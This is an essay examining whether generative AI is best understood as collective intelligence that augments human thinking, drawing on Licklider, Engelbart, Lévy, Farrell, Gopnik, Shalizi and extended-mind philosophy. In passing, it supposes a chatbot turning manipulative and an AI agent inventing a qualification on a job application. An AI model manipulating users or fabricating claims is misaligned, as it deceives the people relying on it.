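# Generative AI as collective intelligence that augments human thinking

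## What the framing claims and where it comes from

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Some researchers hold that it is best understood as collective intelligence, a term for a group's ability to solve problems or make judgments better than its members do alone. On this framing, a person who uses a chatbot is thinking with the recorded knowledge of many other people, and the technology should augment human thinking rather than replace it. The framing competes with a more familiar picture in which these systems are artificial minds, or early versions of them, that gradually take over work from people.

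In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write that a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter enters "a technically mediated relationship with thousands of earlier job applicants", and also with millions of other letter writers and the workers whose ratings helped to train the program. They prefer this description to treating the chatbot as a tool or an agent. As a tool, it would supply phrasing for the applicant's letter much as a word processor supplies spelling. As an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, it would write the letter for the applicant to sign.

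All of these descriptions can be true of the same letter because they concern different things: who is in control, who does the writing, and where the skill comes from. Even an applicant who delegates the whole letter gets one that draws on the skill of earlier applicants. Proponents of the framing therefore have to hold that the origin of the skill matters more, for the purpose at hand, than who controls it or who does the work, since the existence of earlier applicants doesn't establish this by itself. The choice of description also affects which questions people ask. Someone who thinks of a tool asks whether it is easy to control, someone who thinks of an agent asks whether to trust it, and someone who thinks of the earlier applicants asks whose letters they were and whether those people got anything for them.

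### How developers make a large language model

The program behind most chatbots is a large language model. At its core is a set of numbers, the weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, chunks that are mostly whole words and sometimes pieces of words; Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the words "I am writing to apply for the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure looks up the token that the human writer put next, perhaps "position", and shifts the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable in that context. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the procedure drives down the sum

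−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to what the writer actually wrote. The sum is small when the model predicts people's writing well.

This stage, called pre-training, uses trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. Barolo gives the example of Dolma, an open training dataset of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Developers usually add books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia.

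Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it further on demonstrations of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from the preferences of human raters, of whom Farrell and colleagues count tens of thousands.

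For some tasks, a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, so no person has to judge it. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes this kind of training in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its account of a family of six open models. For the largest model, the team trained five specialists, including ones for search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each specialist acts in an environment such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training favours the behaviour that succeeded. The team then merged the specialists into one model. It also used software to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training.

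How much each stage contributes to a finished model depends on whether one counts training time, knowledge or recent gains. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3*, another fully documented family of open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) spent about 47 days on pre-training and its follow-up stages and about nine on everything after. The K2 Team likewise credits pre-training with most of a model's knowledge. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI scaled up pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that leading developers have since put their effort into large amounts of reinforcement learning. The exact proportions in the leading commercial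 models are unknown outside the companies. Barolo notes that these companies usually keep the detailed composition of their training data private.

Developers turn a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools and lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. A job seeker could tell the agent to find work, and it could search job advertisements, read each employer's website, and write and send the application letters. The same model can be used in both this agent and a chatbot that polishes one paragraph.

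### Licklider, Engelbart and Lévy

The hope that computers would extend human thinking is much older than language models. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) took its title from biology, where the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it depend on each other to live. In 1957 Licklider had tried to log his own working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case, he spent several hours on calculations to put six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech against noise into a common form, then needed only a few seconds to compare them. He conceded that he had studied only himself, but drew from the results a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines do the routine work in between.

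Licklider distinguished this partnership from automation. In an automated system, he wrote, the people who remain mostly do what could not feasibly be automated. He also expected the partnership to end. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of the tasks that only brains could do at the time, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would begin doing serious thinking of military significance in 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years to use the symbiosis, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

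Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that the thing to improve is "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology". He called this the H-LAM/T system (a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained). One of his examples was writing an office memo. A person plans it, develops the material, composes, makes a copy and distributes it, partly in the head and partly with pencil and paper, and a machine that made redrafting quick would change how the person did all the other steps. To show the effect of a worse tool, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick, found writing slower and clumsier, and asked what would have become of record-keeping and careful argument in a civilisation with no better pen. In his sense of augmentation, the system as a whole becomes more intelligent while the person's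 native intelligence stays the same. For the job applicant, this means that a better chatbot is one change among several, and that knowing what to ask for and when to distrust a draft are also part of the system.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival schools, in which Licklider saw the computer as a co-equal colleague and Engelbart saw it as a tool. The contrast is useful but overdrawn. Licklider did compare using a computer to thinking with a colleague, but he left people to set the goals and do the evaluations, "at least in the early years", and gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

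Neither text contains the idea that the machine's ability comes from other people's thought. Licklider imagined a network of "thinking centers" that would take over the functions of libraries, but he ruled out storing all the scientific literature in computer memory and expected books to remain in use. Engelbart expressly set aside the value that comes from cooperation between people when he discussed writing as an aid to thought.

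The collective part of the framing comes from the philosopher Pierre Lévy, who published a book on collective intelligence in 1994. The best-known part of his definition, which Michael Nielsen copied out in his notes *“Collective Intelligence”, by Pierre Levy*, is "No one knows everything, everyone knows something, all knowledge resides in humanity". With the early internet in mind, Lévy wanted networks through which people could find out what others knew, recognise one another's skills and coordinate them in real time. He also held that human relations and invention could never be fully automated, whereas Licklider had been ready to concede nearly everything to machines eventually. Nielsen was unconvinced by the economic forecast that Lévy based on this claim. Lévy's writing is openly visionary, and in a later essay, *Collective Intelligence: A Civilisation*, he described his method as "not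 that of scientific prediction but rather of poetic imagination".

Lévy has since applied the idea to generative AI. In *Artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), he wrote that this kind of AI "extends and amplifies the collective intelligence that produced the data". In *Collective Intelligence and AI* (2026), a text for schoolteachers, he describes generative AI as a statistical compression of digital memory and as an interface between accumulated collective intelligence and the living intelligence of students and teachers. Vasilaki's *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes rethinking language models as collective knowledge.

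In the 1990s, Lévy used "collective intelligence" to mean living people who know of one another and coordinate. But the earlier job applicants in a model's training data do not coordinate, and most don't know they are contributing. Lévy's partial answer is that users keep adding to the common store with their questions and comments, and that communities form around the systems, such as the million or more people who were trading prompts on the image generator Midjourney's servers in 2023. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, goes further and credits Licklider and Engelbart with a theory of collective intelligence. That is a generous reading of two texts mainly about one person and a machine, though Licklider's network of centres gives it some support.

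### The argument in four premises

No one author sets out the whole case for the framing. One can assemble it from these writings as follows.

1. (Source) A model's competence comes from the recorded thought and judgement of many people.
2. (Joint system) What people do with a model is the work of a system that consists of people and model together.
3. (Complementarity) People and model together do better than either does alone.
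4. (Choice) Whether AI augments or replaces people depends on how people describe, design and govern it.

Conclusion: the best way to understand generative AI is as collective intelligence that augments human cognition.

Premise 1 is close to trivial in its weak form. A physicist's competence also comes largely from what other people wrote down, and nobody calls her a collective intelligence for that reason. A proponent needs the stronger claim that the model's abilities stay close enough to their human sources to be explained by what people have already done. That claim is hardest to defend for abilities that come from training against a verifier, because the winning answer may be one that no person ever wrote. Even the strong form does not by itself establish collective intelligence, which is a capacity of a group. It establishes only that the model draws on a collection of many people's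 thought, and a library is also such a collection but does not solve problems.

Premise 2 has to close that gap, which requires a rule for what counts as part of the system. The rule is easy to apply to an applicant who argues with the chatbot over every sentence, but harder to apply to one who types "find me a job" and leaves an agent to send forty letters overnight. If the second applicant still counts as part of the system, then almost any use of a machine is joint work and the premise excludes almost nothing. If not, the premise holds for some uses of generative AI and fails for others.

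Testing premise 3 requires choosing what to compare the pair with. Licklider predicted that his partnership would work much more effectively "than man alone", and Engelbart intended his system to show more intelligence than an unaided human. Licklider expected machines to do much thinking by themselves one day, but neither he nor Engelbart compared the pair with the machine alone, which in 1960 could rival people only in restricted areas. Today the machine alone is the harder standard to beat. If the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, the person has a reason to use the model, but an employer has a reason to do without the person. Proponents therefore have to show synergy, in which the pair outperforms both the person alone and the model alone, and specify the tasks and the measure.

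Premise 4 is a causal claim about designers, companies and governments. In Tong's version, a team will put human control first if it believes it is building an augmenting tool, but may put the machine's autonomy first if it believes it is building a partner. Establishing the premise would require evidence that such beliefs change products, and that they still do so when cost and competition favor the opposite choice.

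### Three readings of the conclusion

People who accept the framing may be agreeing to different things. The framing can describe what generative AI is, as when Lévy calls it a compression of digital memory. It can also be advice on how to study AI. Farrell and colleagues describe large models as a cultural and social technology, comparable to print or markets, but they add that changing the terms of the debate "would lead to better research" because social scientists and computer scientists could then combine what they know. Finally, it can be a recommendation on what to build and how to use it, as when Lévy tells teachers that AI must not replace human interaction. In one abstract, Halpin both describes language models as a statistical model of human language on the web and hopes for an AI that serves humanity and not a technocratic elite.

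The description can be true while the recommendation is false, because where a skill came from does not settle who should exercise it. For example, an employer might receive ten thousand cover letters and have a model rank them, with no recruiter reading any. The model's competence would come from human writing in the sense of premise 1, yet it would replace the recruiters. If it also ranked the letters more fairly than tired recruiters do, replacing them might be the right choice.

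The case for augmentation can also hold for a system that is not collective intelligence. A system that learned everything by trial and error against verifiers, without any human text, would be no one's collective intelligence, yet people might have even more reason to design it as an aid and keep the decisions themselves. Licklider took a similar position. The computers he knew were not derived from anyone's writing, and he expected their successors to overtake the brain, but he still recommended partnership.

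Whether researchers should use a description is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Economists learn a lot by treating a firm as a single decision-maker, although a firm is many people. Similarly, a sociologist might discover why cover letters are growing alike by treating the model as a summary of past letters, even if it is also more than that. An accurate description can also be a poor guide to a particular study. If an AI agent invents a qualification on an application form, accurate facts about its training text may do little to help a researcher predict when it will do so again.

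The four premises don't support the recommendation on their own, because they only describe how things are or what depends on what. To conclude what anyone ought to build, a proponent also has to claim that augmenting people is better than replacing them, and to say whether it is better for the applicant, the employer, or the people whose letters went into the training data.

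## The model as a summary of what other people have written

The most developed case for premise 1 is an article by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They draw a much larger conclusion from the premise. They argue that if a large model is a cultural and social technology, people should not view it primarily as an intelligent agent, and making it bigger won't turn it into one.

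The cultural half of the thesis comes from Gopnik. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, she describes cultural technologies as those that give people access to information others have created, with examples ranging from writing to Wikipedia. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, narrows the definition. All technologies are cultural in the loose sense that people pass them on to one another, but a cultural technology in the strict sense changes how people pass things on, as printing did. Being a cultural technology does not determine how much a technology matters. Steam power transformed cultures without being a cultural technology, and Farrell and colleagues allow that a genuine one might have limited effects.

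### Prices and other lossy summaries

The social half starts from arrangements that combine more information than any one person could handle. The standard example is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. Suppose tin becomes more expensive. A manufacturer of food cans doesn't need to know whether a mine has flooded or an electronics firm has found a new use for the metal, because in either case the sensible response is to use less tin. The price summarizes many facts about mines, ships and factories in one number that people can act on without knowing those facts.

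Complexity scientists call this kind of description a coarse-graining. It lumps many detailed states of the world together and keeps only what matters for some purpose. Because many different states share the same summary, nobody can work backwards from the summary to the details. The flooded mine and the new use for tin may produce the same price. An election result counts enthusiastic and grudging votes alike, and a government form reduces a complicated household to a ticked box. Sometimes the lost detail turns out to be the important part. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up.

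Large models, on this account, do for written and pictured culture what prices do for the economy. Shalizi gives the statistical version. A prompt restricts attention to texts that begin in a certain way, and the answer is a random draw from the possible continuations. Most prompts have no exact precedent, so the model has to borrow from similar ones, which statisticians call smoothing. A simple smoother estimates the probability that word w comes after context c as

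p(w | c) = Σᵢ K(c, cᵢ) · 1[wᵢ = w] / Σᵢ K(c, cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the contexts in the collected texts, wᵢ is the word that came next in each, 1[wᵢ = w] equals one when that word was w and zero otherwise, and K measures how alike two contexts are. In effect every earlier writer gets a vote on the next word, and the vote counts for more the closer that writer's situation was to the present one. A language model keeps no such list of contexts and acquires its measure of similarity in training, but Shalizi regards its attention mechanism, the component that weighs the earlier words of a text, as smoothing of this kind.

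The formula implies that a draft will be worse when there are fewer similar letters to draw on. Many people have applied for nursing jobs, but very few have had to explain nine years in a monastery. For that applicant, the smoother borrows from letters about other gaps, perhaps parental leave or illness, so the draft may read well but fit the applicant's situation badly. Farrell and colleagues expect models in general to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones.

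The word "summary" fits large models imperfectly, because their outputs can include things that nobody put in. Farrell and colleagues call these models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Unlike a JPEG, a model can also recast an ornate argument in plain language, or write a letter for a job that did not exist when training ended. Farrell and colleagues recognise this, and it is one reason they compare models not only to library catalogues but also to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise what they summarise.

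### Lanier's collaboration

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had defended a similar view two years earlier. In *There Is No A.I.*, an essay in The New Yorker (2023), he called the new systems "an innovative form of social collaboration". He wrote that GPT-4 is something like a version of Wikipedia with much more data, mashed together using statistics. *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a talk recorded by UCTV, describes this view as a figure/ground inversion, after the drawings that look like a vase or two faces depending on what the viewer takes as background. Most people see the AI as a participant and the training data as background, while Lanier sees the people who made the data as the participants.

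He wants developers to trace each output to the people who most influenced it, partly so that those people can be paid and partly to explain misbehaviour. If a chatbot becomes manipulative, a useful explanation would be the particular soap opera or piece of fan fiction behind the pattern. Influence functions are a statistical tool for this sort of tracing. For a training document z and an output y, the influence is

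I(z, y) = d/dε log p_ε(y), taken at ε = 0

where p_ε is the model that training would have produced if document z had counted for slightly more, by an amount ε. A large positive value means that the document made the output more probable. With the right tools and access, according to the lecture slides by Shalizi that the economist DeLong (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, reprints, one can quantify every training document's influence on every response. Few people outside the companies have that access. Still, the method gives premise 1 something that most claims about the nature of AI lack, which is a quantity to estimate.

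The word "collaboration" has the same problem as Lévy's "collective intelligence", which is that most of the contributors don't know they are contributing. Lanier's position is also more modest than his slogans. He now says that anyone who opens the black box will find only people inside, as TechCentral.ie reports. Yet he conceded in the 2023 essay that "we retain the option of classifying the software in different ways", and in USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down* he says that thinking of AI as a creature and thinking of it as collaboration are equivalent from a strict technical point of view. If they are equivalent, no new theorem or long-running agent could refute the collaboration view, but the view also gives no factual support to the claim that a model isn't an agent. Lanier is offering advice about where to look, and it is worth following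 only if it makes systems safer or fairer.

### Why people see an agent

Farrell and colleagues mean their thesis as a statement of fact, so they need to explain why so many users disagree with it. They argue that people find large social systems hard to think about and turn them into characters. Stories have always passed on information through invented agents, and the article presents chatbots as successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. The law similarly treats a company as a person.

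Farrell's August 2025 newsletter essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, also draws on cognitive anthropology. Scott Atran argues that natural selection gave people a mechanism for detecting predators, protectors and prey, which also leads them to see faces in clouds and hear voices in the wind. Dan Sperber argues that from birth, people expect speech to be relevant to them. This used to be a safe assumption because fluent language almost always came from a person.

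All this explains how people could mistake a model for an agent if it were not one. But people who are too quick to detect agents also detect real ones, such as a predator in the grass, so this tendency is not evidence that models aren't agents. Showing that would require evidence about the models themselves.

### Passing knowledge on and finding it out

Gopnik and her co-authors hold that models transmit knowledge but do not discover it. Farrell traces this part of the view to an earlier paper by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik. A child, by contrast, has to work out the structure of a new and changing world from the data that reach the senses, which is called an inverse problem, and solves it by doing things and watching what happens. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik tells the economist Tyler Cowen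 about a video of her son at two, with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the spoon on the side, turns things over and tries whatever else he can do with them instead of trying to eat. She thinks scientists work this way more often than they admit in their grant applications.

A language model learns from what people wrote down after such experiments, and pre-training gives it no way to examine the avocado itself. The 2025 article therefore assigns perceiving, acting, revising models of the world and setting new goals to people, and spreading the results to cultural technologies. It says that an artificial system could in principle find things out too, since brains do, but describes all systems attempting this at the time of writing as "very far from these human capacities".

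Shalizi makes the same contrast using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in symbols, conventions and habits of reasoning. The alphabet took intelligence to invent, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi writes that large models will make intellect available on demand, but not creative intelligence. He doesn't mean this as an insult, because shared conventions are useful. Scientific papers follow standard formulas so that readers can quickly find which reagents the experimenters used, and someone with access to the formulas of many traditions can do more than someone with access to one. In the slides of his March 2026 lecture, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he calls generative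 AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

### From where it came to what it is

Barzun's distinction doesn't fit scholars well, because they rely on stored intellect but sometimes refute their teachers. We can't predict whether a scholar will do this from where she learned things. Similarly, premise 1 doesn't establish that a model is only a channel for what others have thought.

*Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, a Microsoft blog post by two researchers, draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl to argue that language carries traces of lived experience. On this view, words such as "red" and "larger than" express relations that people first encountered by living among things, and models learn how these words relate to one another. The post concludes that models can extend patterns already present in language, but that a "structural boundary" prevents them from forming genuinely new conceptual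 relations as people do. The premises are plausible, but the boundary doesn't follow from them, because people often form new relations out of old words. For example, mathematicians developed the concept of infinite-dimensional spaces without ever having experienced one.

As evidence, the post also reports that larger models have improved faster at fluency and factual recall than at combining concepts in new ways. This trend does not establish a limit on what models can do. It is also hard to reconcile with a result described by Schneier (2026) in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry using ideas from algebraic number theory, a field whose experts had had no particular reason to work on the problem. If this is not a new conceptual relation, the two researchers need to explain what would count as one.

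In October 2025, Cowen told Gopnik that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, could already prove some theorems, and that her article with Farrell had not considered them. She replied that the web contains worked solutions, so a model can pick up the statistical pattern of the steps and reproduce it in another context, like a child in a multiplication class who has learned the formula. When he said that GPT-5 would beat him on an economics test, she asked whether he or the Berkeley library knew more.

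The library comparison fails on the point in dispute, because a library produces no proof until a reader does the work. The child in the multiplication class is a better comparison, but it considerably weakens Gopnik's argument, because a child who applies the formula to numbers she has never seen is multiplying. Gopnik could insist that real reasoning requires more than applying known patterns to new cases, but then most of what people do in examinations, and much of what they do in laboratories, would not count as real reasoning.

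### Training against a checker

There is a further difficulty that has nothing to do with scholars. The 2025 article describes training as the fitting of a model to human text, with human raters to improve the result. That description doesn't cover reinforcement learning against a program that checks the answers, which raises the average of

R(y), over answers y that the model itself produces

where R is the checker's score. Human text, the target of pre-training, doesn't appear in this expression, so nothing in it ties the best-scoring answer to what people have written.

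In a 2025 footnote, Shalizi writes that developers need not match the distribution of the training text, and that human ratings already pull models away from it to some extent. He thinks the possibilities are huge. His example is a hobbyist's image generator for a fantasy world, which by then was trained almost exclusively on the output of its own earlier versions. It was almost the only use of AI images he had seen that he found artistically interesting. The generator must have begun as a summary of what other people had drawn, but it is hard to describe the later version that way.

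The best defense of premise 1 is that the second procedure can reinforce only answers the model already produces occasionally. A model with random weights would emit gibberish, so it would have practically no correct answers to hard problems to learn from. Pre-training on human text makes the early attempts good enough that some succeed. People also devised the programming languages, the axioms of mathematics and the rules for checking answers. The model's competence therefore still depends on human thought but is no longer limited by it, and each round of training can carry the model further from its sources. Influence functions help less here because the successful attempts came from the model and can't be traced to particular authors.

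### Goals and thermostats

Shalizi denies that language models have goals even in the way that a thermostat has one. Prompting a model to be an agent, he writes, only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. A thermostat is a modest standard for having a goal, since it only detects the difference between the actual temperature and the set one and acts to reduce it, without beliefs or desires.

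Unlike a chatbot that drafts one letter and stops, a coding agent contains such a loop. It runs a program's tests, reads the error messages, changes the code and runs the tests again until they pass. By Shalizi's standard, this system has a goal. He could reply that the goal belongs to the whole system of model, scaffolding and user, and that the model itself only predicts text, much as the wire in a thermostat has no goal by itself. That reply is fair for a model that has only been pre-trained. It is less convincing for a model that developers have repeatedly rewarded for finishing long tasks, because the tendency to persist is then partly in the weights.

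In another 2025 essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell takes up Shalizi's remark that markets and bureaucracies show an implacable drive to expand, although they are not intelligent in any familiar sense. Both writers prefer the word "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sound too human. But if a social technology can have drives, calling something a social technology doesn't show that it pursues nothing. An agent that sends forty applications overnight could also be a social technology.

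Farrell and colleagues use a more demanding definition of an intelligent agent, as something that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds and revises models of that world, and designs new goals. The overnight applicant acts, and it may change its approach after a string of rejections, but its main goal came from the user. Whether it is an agent in their sense depends on how much weight one gives to designing new goals, and the cover letters in its training data don't help to decide that.

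### The claim of 2025 in December 2026

Gopnik told Cowen that she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and so revealed something about the world that the people around it had not known. Cowen thought that AI was already doing this in biology. A few months later, the robotics researcher Eric Jang gave a smaller example. While rebuilding the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Jang (2026) had the model Claude propose hypotheses, draw conclusions and suggest which experiments to run next. This meets Gopnik's requirement that the system design experiments, but it doesn't clearly show that the system revealed something new about the world, since Jang was catching up on techniques that others had developed and the experiments took place inside a computer.

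AI has now produced new knowledge in mathematics. Claude solved a problem that had occupied the computer scientist Donald Knuth for weeks, and Knuth, whom Willison (2026) quotes, called it an advance in "creative problem solving". By November 2026 mathematicians had an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In mathematics, "very far" is no longer true. These results also count against the article's broader claim that large models hallucinate because they have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply sample text. A system that finds correct proofs of previously unproved statements is tracking truth in at least one domain, whatever conception it has. But a proof requires no contact with the physical world, so the results do not bear on Gopnik's point about avocados, or on how far models are from learning about the physical world by acting in it.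 In October 2025 she still saw a giant gap between what language models could do and what robots could do.

Defenders can still argue that the models are recombining what people already knew. Schneier made the best case for this in August 2026. He wrote that the AI results up to then were either counterexamples or known techniques that nobody had thought of applying to the problem, and that none required an extensive new theory. Noam Brown of OpenAI said much the same of his company's model Astra, which "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. Farrell and colleagues partly anticipated such results in 2025, when they expected large models to reveal patterns that no individual could see and to find gaps between fields of expertise that might usefully be bridged. Solving a geometry problem with number theory is close to what they expected.

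This defence supports the premise better than the conclusion. Very few mathematicians build a new branch of their subject, yet nobody regards the rest as card catalogues. Schneier also wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he expected the limit he described to be overcome "sooner rather than later". The mathematician Collas (2026) replies differently in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that the product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems and proofs were always its residue. That may be right about why mathematics is worth doing, but it doesn't settle what kind of system produced the proofs.

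In another footnote, Shalizi observed that markets, bureaucracies and scientific disciplines accomplish feats beyond any individual mind. He was unsure whether cultural traditions do, and if large models did, he had no idea what the feats might be: "Maybe we'll find out." The theorems look like an example. Defenders of the thesis can best reply that a market can outdo every trader in it, yet no one concludes that the market is a person. Extraordinary results alone don't make a system an agent, though drawing on human sources doesn't prevent it from being one.

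Neither Gopnik nor Shalizi has softened the central claim in their 2026 talks. The announcement of one of Gopnik's talks, HowTheLightGetsIn's *human minds are not machines*, again describes models as summarising what people have produced, while people explore, play and care. The literary scholar Ted Underwood defends the view on other grounds in *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025). He points out that humans are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos and that language, with the culture it carries, made most of the difference. He therefore sees no reason to treat culture as second best to the intelligence some researchers had hoped for, or to doubt that models of culture could lead people to new ways of thinking. On his reading, the events of 2026 do not undermine the thesis, because it never implied that models would be weak.

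### The version of premise 1 that holds up

A defensible form of premise 1 is that a model's competence starts from the recorded thought and judgement of many people and continues to depend on languages, methods, problems and standards of correctness that people made, although the model can reach results that none of them reached. This is stronger than the trivial version, because a system that learned everything without human text would not satisfy it. It helps explain why models do best where many people have written before and why their errors cluster in unusual cases. This form drops the idea that what people have already done can explain everything a model does.

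In this form, the premise does not support the conclusion that the model is not an agent. Whether a system is an agent depends on what it does: whether it acts on its surroundings, corrects itself and keeps working towards a goal, and, on the demanding definition, whether it sets its own goals. A chatbot that polishes one paragraph does none of these things, so it would not be an agent even if it had learned to write from nobody. A system that applies for jobs all night does most of them, and this remains true even though it learned from what earlier applicants wrote.

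## Whether a person and a model form one thinking system

The case of the applicant whose agent sends forty letters overnight also tests premise 2, which holds that what people do with a model is the work of both. On a weak reading, which nobody disputes, this means that she gave the instruction and the model wrote the letters. On a stronger reading, the thinking itself takes place across both of them, so it is wrong to say that she thought and the software helped. Philosophers debated the stronger reading for two decades, using notebooks and calculators as examples, and developed some fairly exact tests for it.

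### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 300 milliseconds to rotate a shape with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 to rotate it in their heads. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often rotate a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers concluded that this rotation is part of the player's thinking. They relied on what later writers call the parity principle: if a part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

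Clark and Chalmers's better-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. Saying instead that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address would add an extra clause about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, whereas nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

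Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, although they were unsure whether belief requires that. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these tests for most people. Phones have since made it constantly available and easy to consult, so the remaining test is acceptance.

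A chatbot also differs from the notebook in when its content is created. Otto's entry exists before he looks it up, whereas a model generates its answer when someone asks and may generate a different one an hour later. Often, then, the answer did not exist for the user to believe or approve beforehand. The part of a chatbot most like Otto's notebook is stored information the user once confirmed, such as a file of her employment dates. Tetris is a better precedent for a newly written cover letter because it concerns a process rather than a stored belief.

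In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark extends the idea to generative AI. He writes that it is "our basic nature" to build thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources, and he wants people to rethink both the threats and the promises of AI with this in mind. He may well be right about humans in general, but we would still need a way to tell which exchanges with a chatbot produce such a system and which are more like asking a stranger for directions.

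### Hutchins's navigation team

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Sailors on the two sides of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and reported the bearings by telephone. Another crew member logged the bearings, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No one worked out the position alone, and the crew relied on the chart for some of the geometry, so Hutchins treated the team and its instruments together as the unit that does the computing.

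This approach is called distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the two traditions by their level of analysis: theorists of the extended mind ask when a resource belongs to one person's mind, while researchers of distributed cognition ask how people, objects and established practices coordinate the work.

Trust plays a different part in the two views. Three bearing lines on a chart usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a large triangle is a sign that someone has misread a bearing. A number can belong to the system without anyone on the bridge accepting it automatically, because catching bad numbers is part of what the system does. On this view, an applicant who finds a wrong date in a draft and sends it back is still part of the joint system, because checking the draft is part of its work.

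However, the approach leaves the system's boundary very loose. The telephone, the log and the people who surveyed the coast all contributed to working out the ship's position, and where the system ends depends largely on what the investigator wants to explain.

### Checking and trusting

Clark later wrote that, to meet the acceptance condition, information from the resource "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", unlike other people's opinions (quoted in Adams and Aizawa, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*). But a chatbot might invent a court ruling, so a sensible lawyer scrutinizes its output. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". The model is then an adviser to anyone who checks its output, though it may be part of an extended mind for someone who never does. This is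 a problem for the framing, because premise 2 would hold best for people who use AI badly by not checking it.

One could require a little less trust before counting a tool as part of someone's thinking. People sometimes doubt their memories, and Inga might look up the address if she had gone to the wrong street last week. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on and doesn't question it when everything seems to be going well. She trusts it by default but can suspend that trust, roughly as people do with their own memories. This works for her because she soon notices a wrong turn, whereas an invented court ruling in a fluent paragraph looks the same as a real one.

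Trust can also be limited to a subject. Clark and Chalmers allowed for this with a waiter who might hold someone's beliefs about their favourite meals and nothing else. A lawyer could rely on a model for grammar but never for precedents. The studies of overconfident models that Margondai and colleagues cite date from 2024 and 2025, and a more reliable model would deserve trust on more subjects. Part of the conflict therefore comes from how often models make mistakes, and that part could ease without any change in the philosophy.

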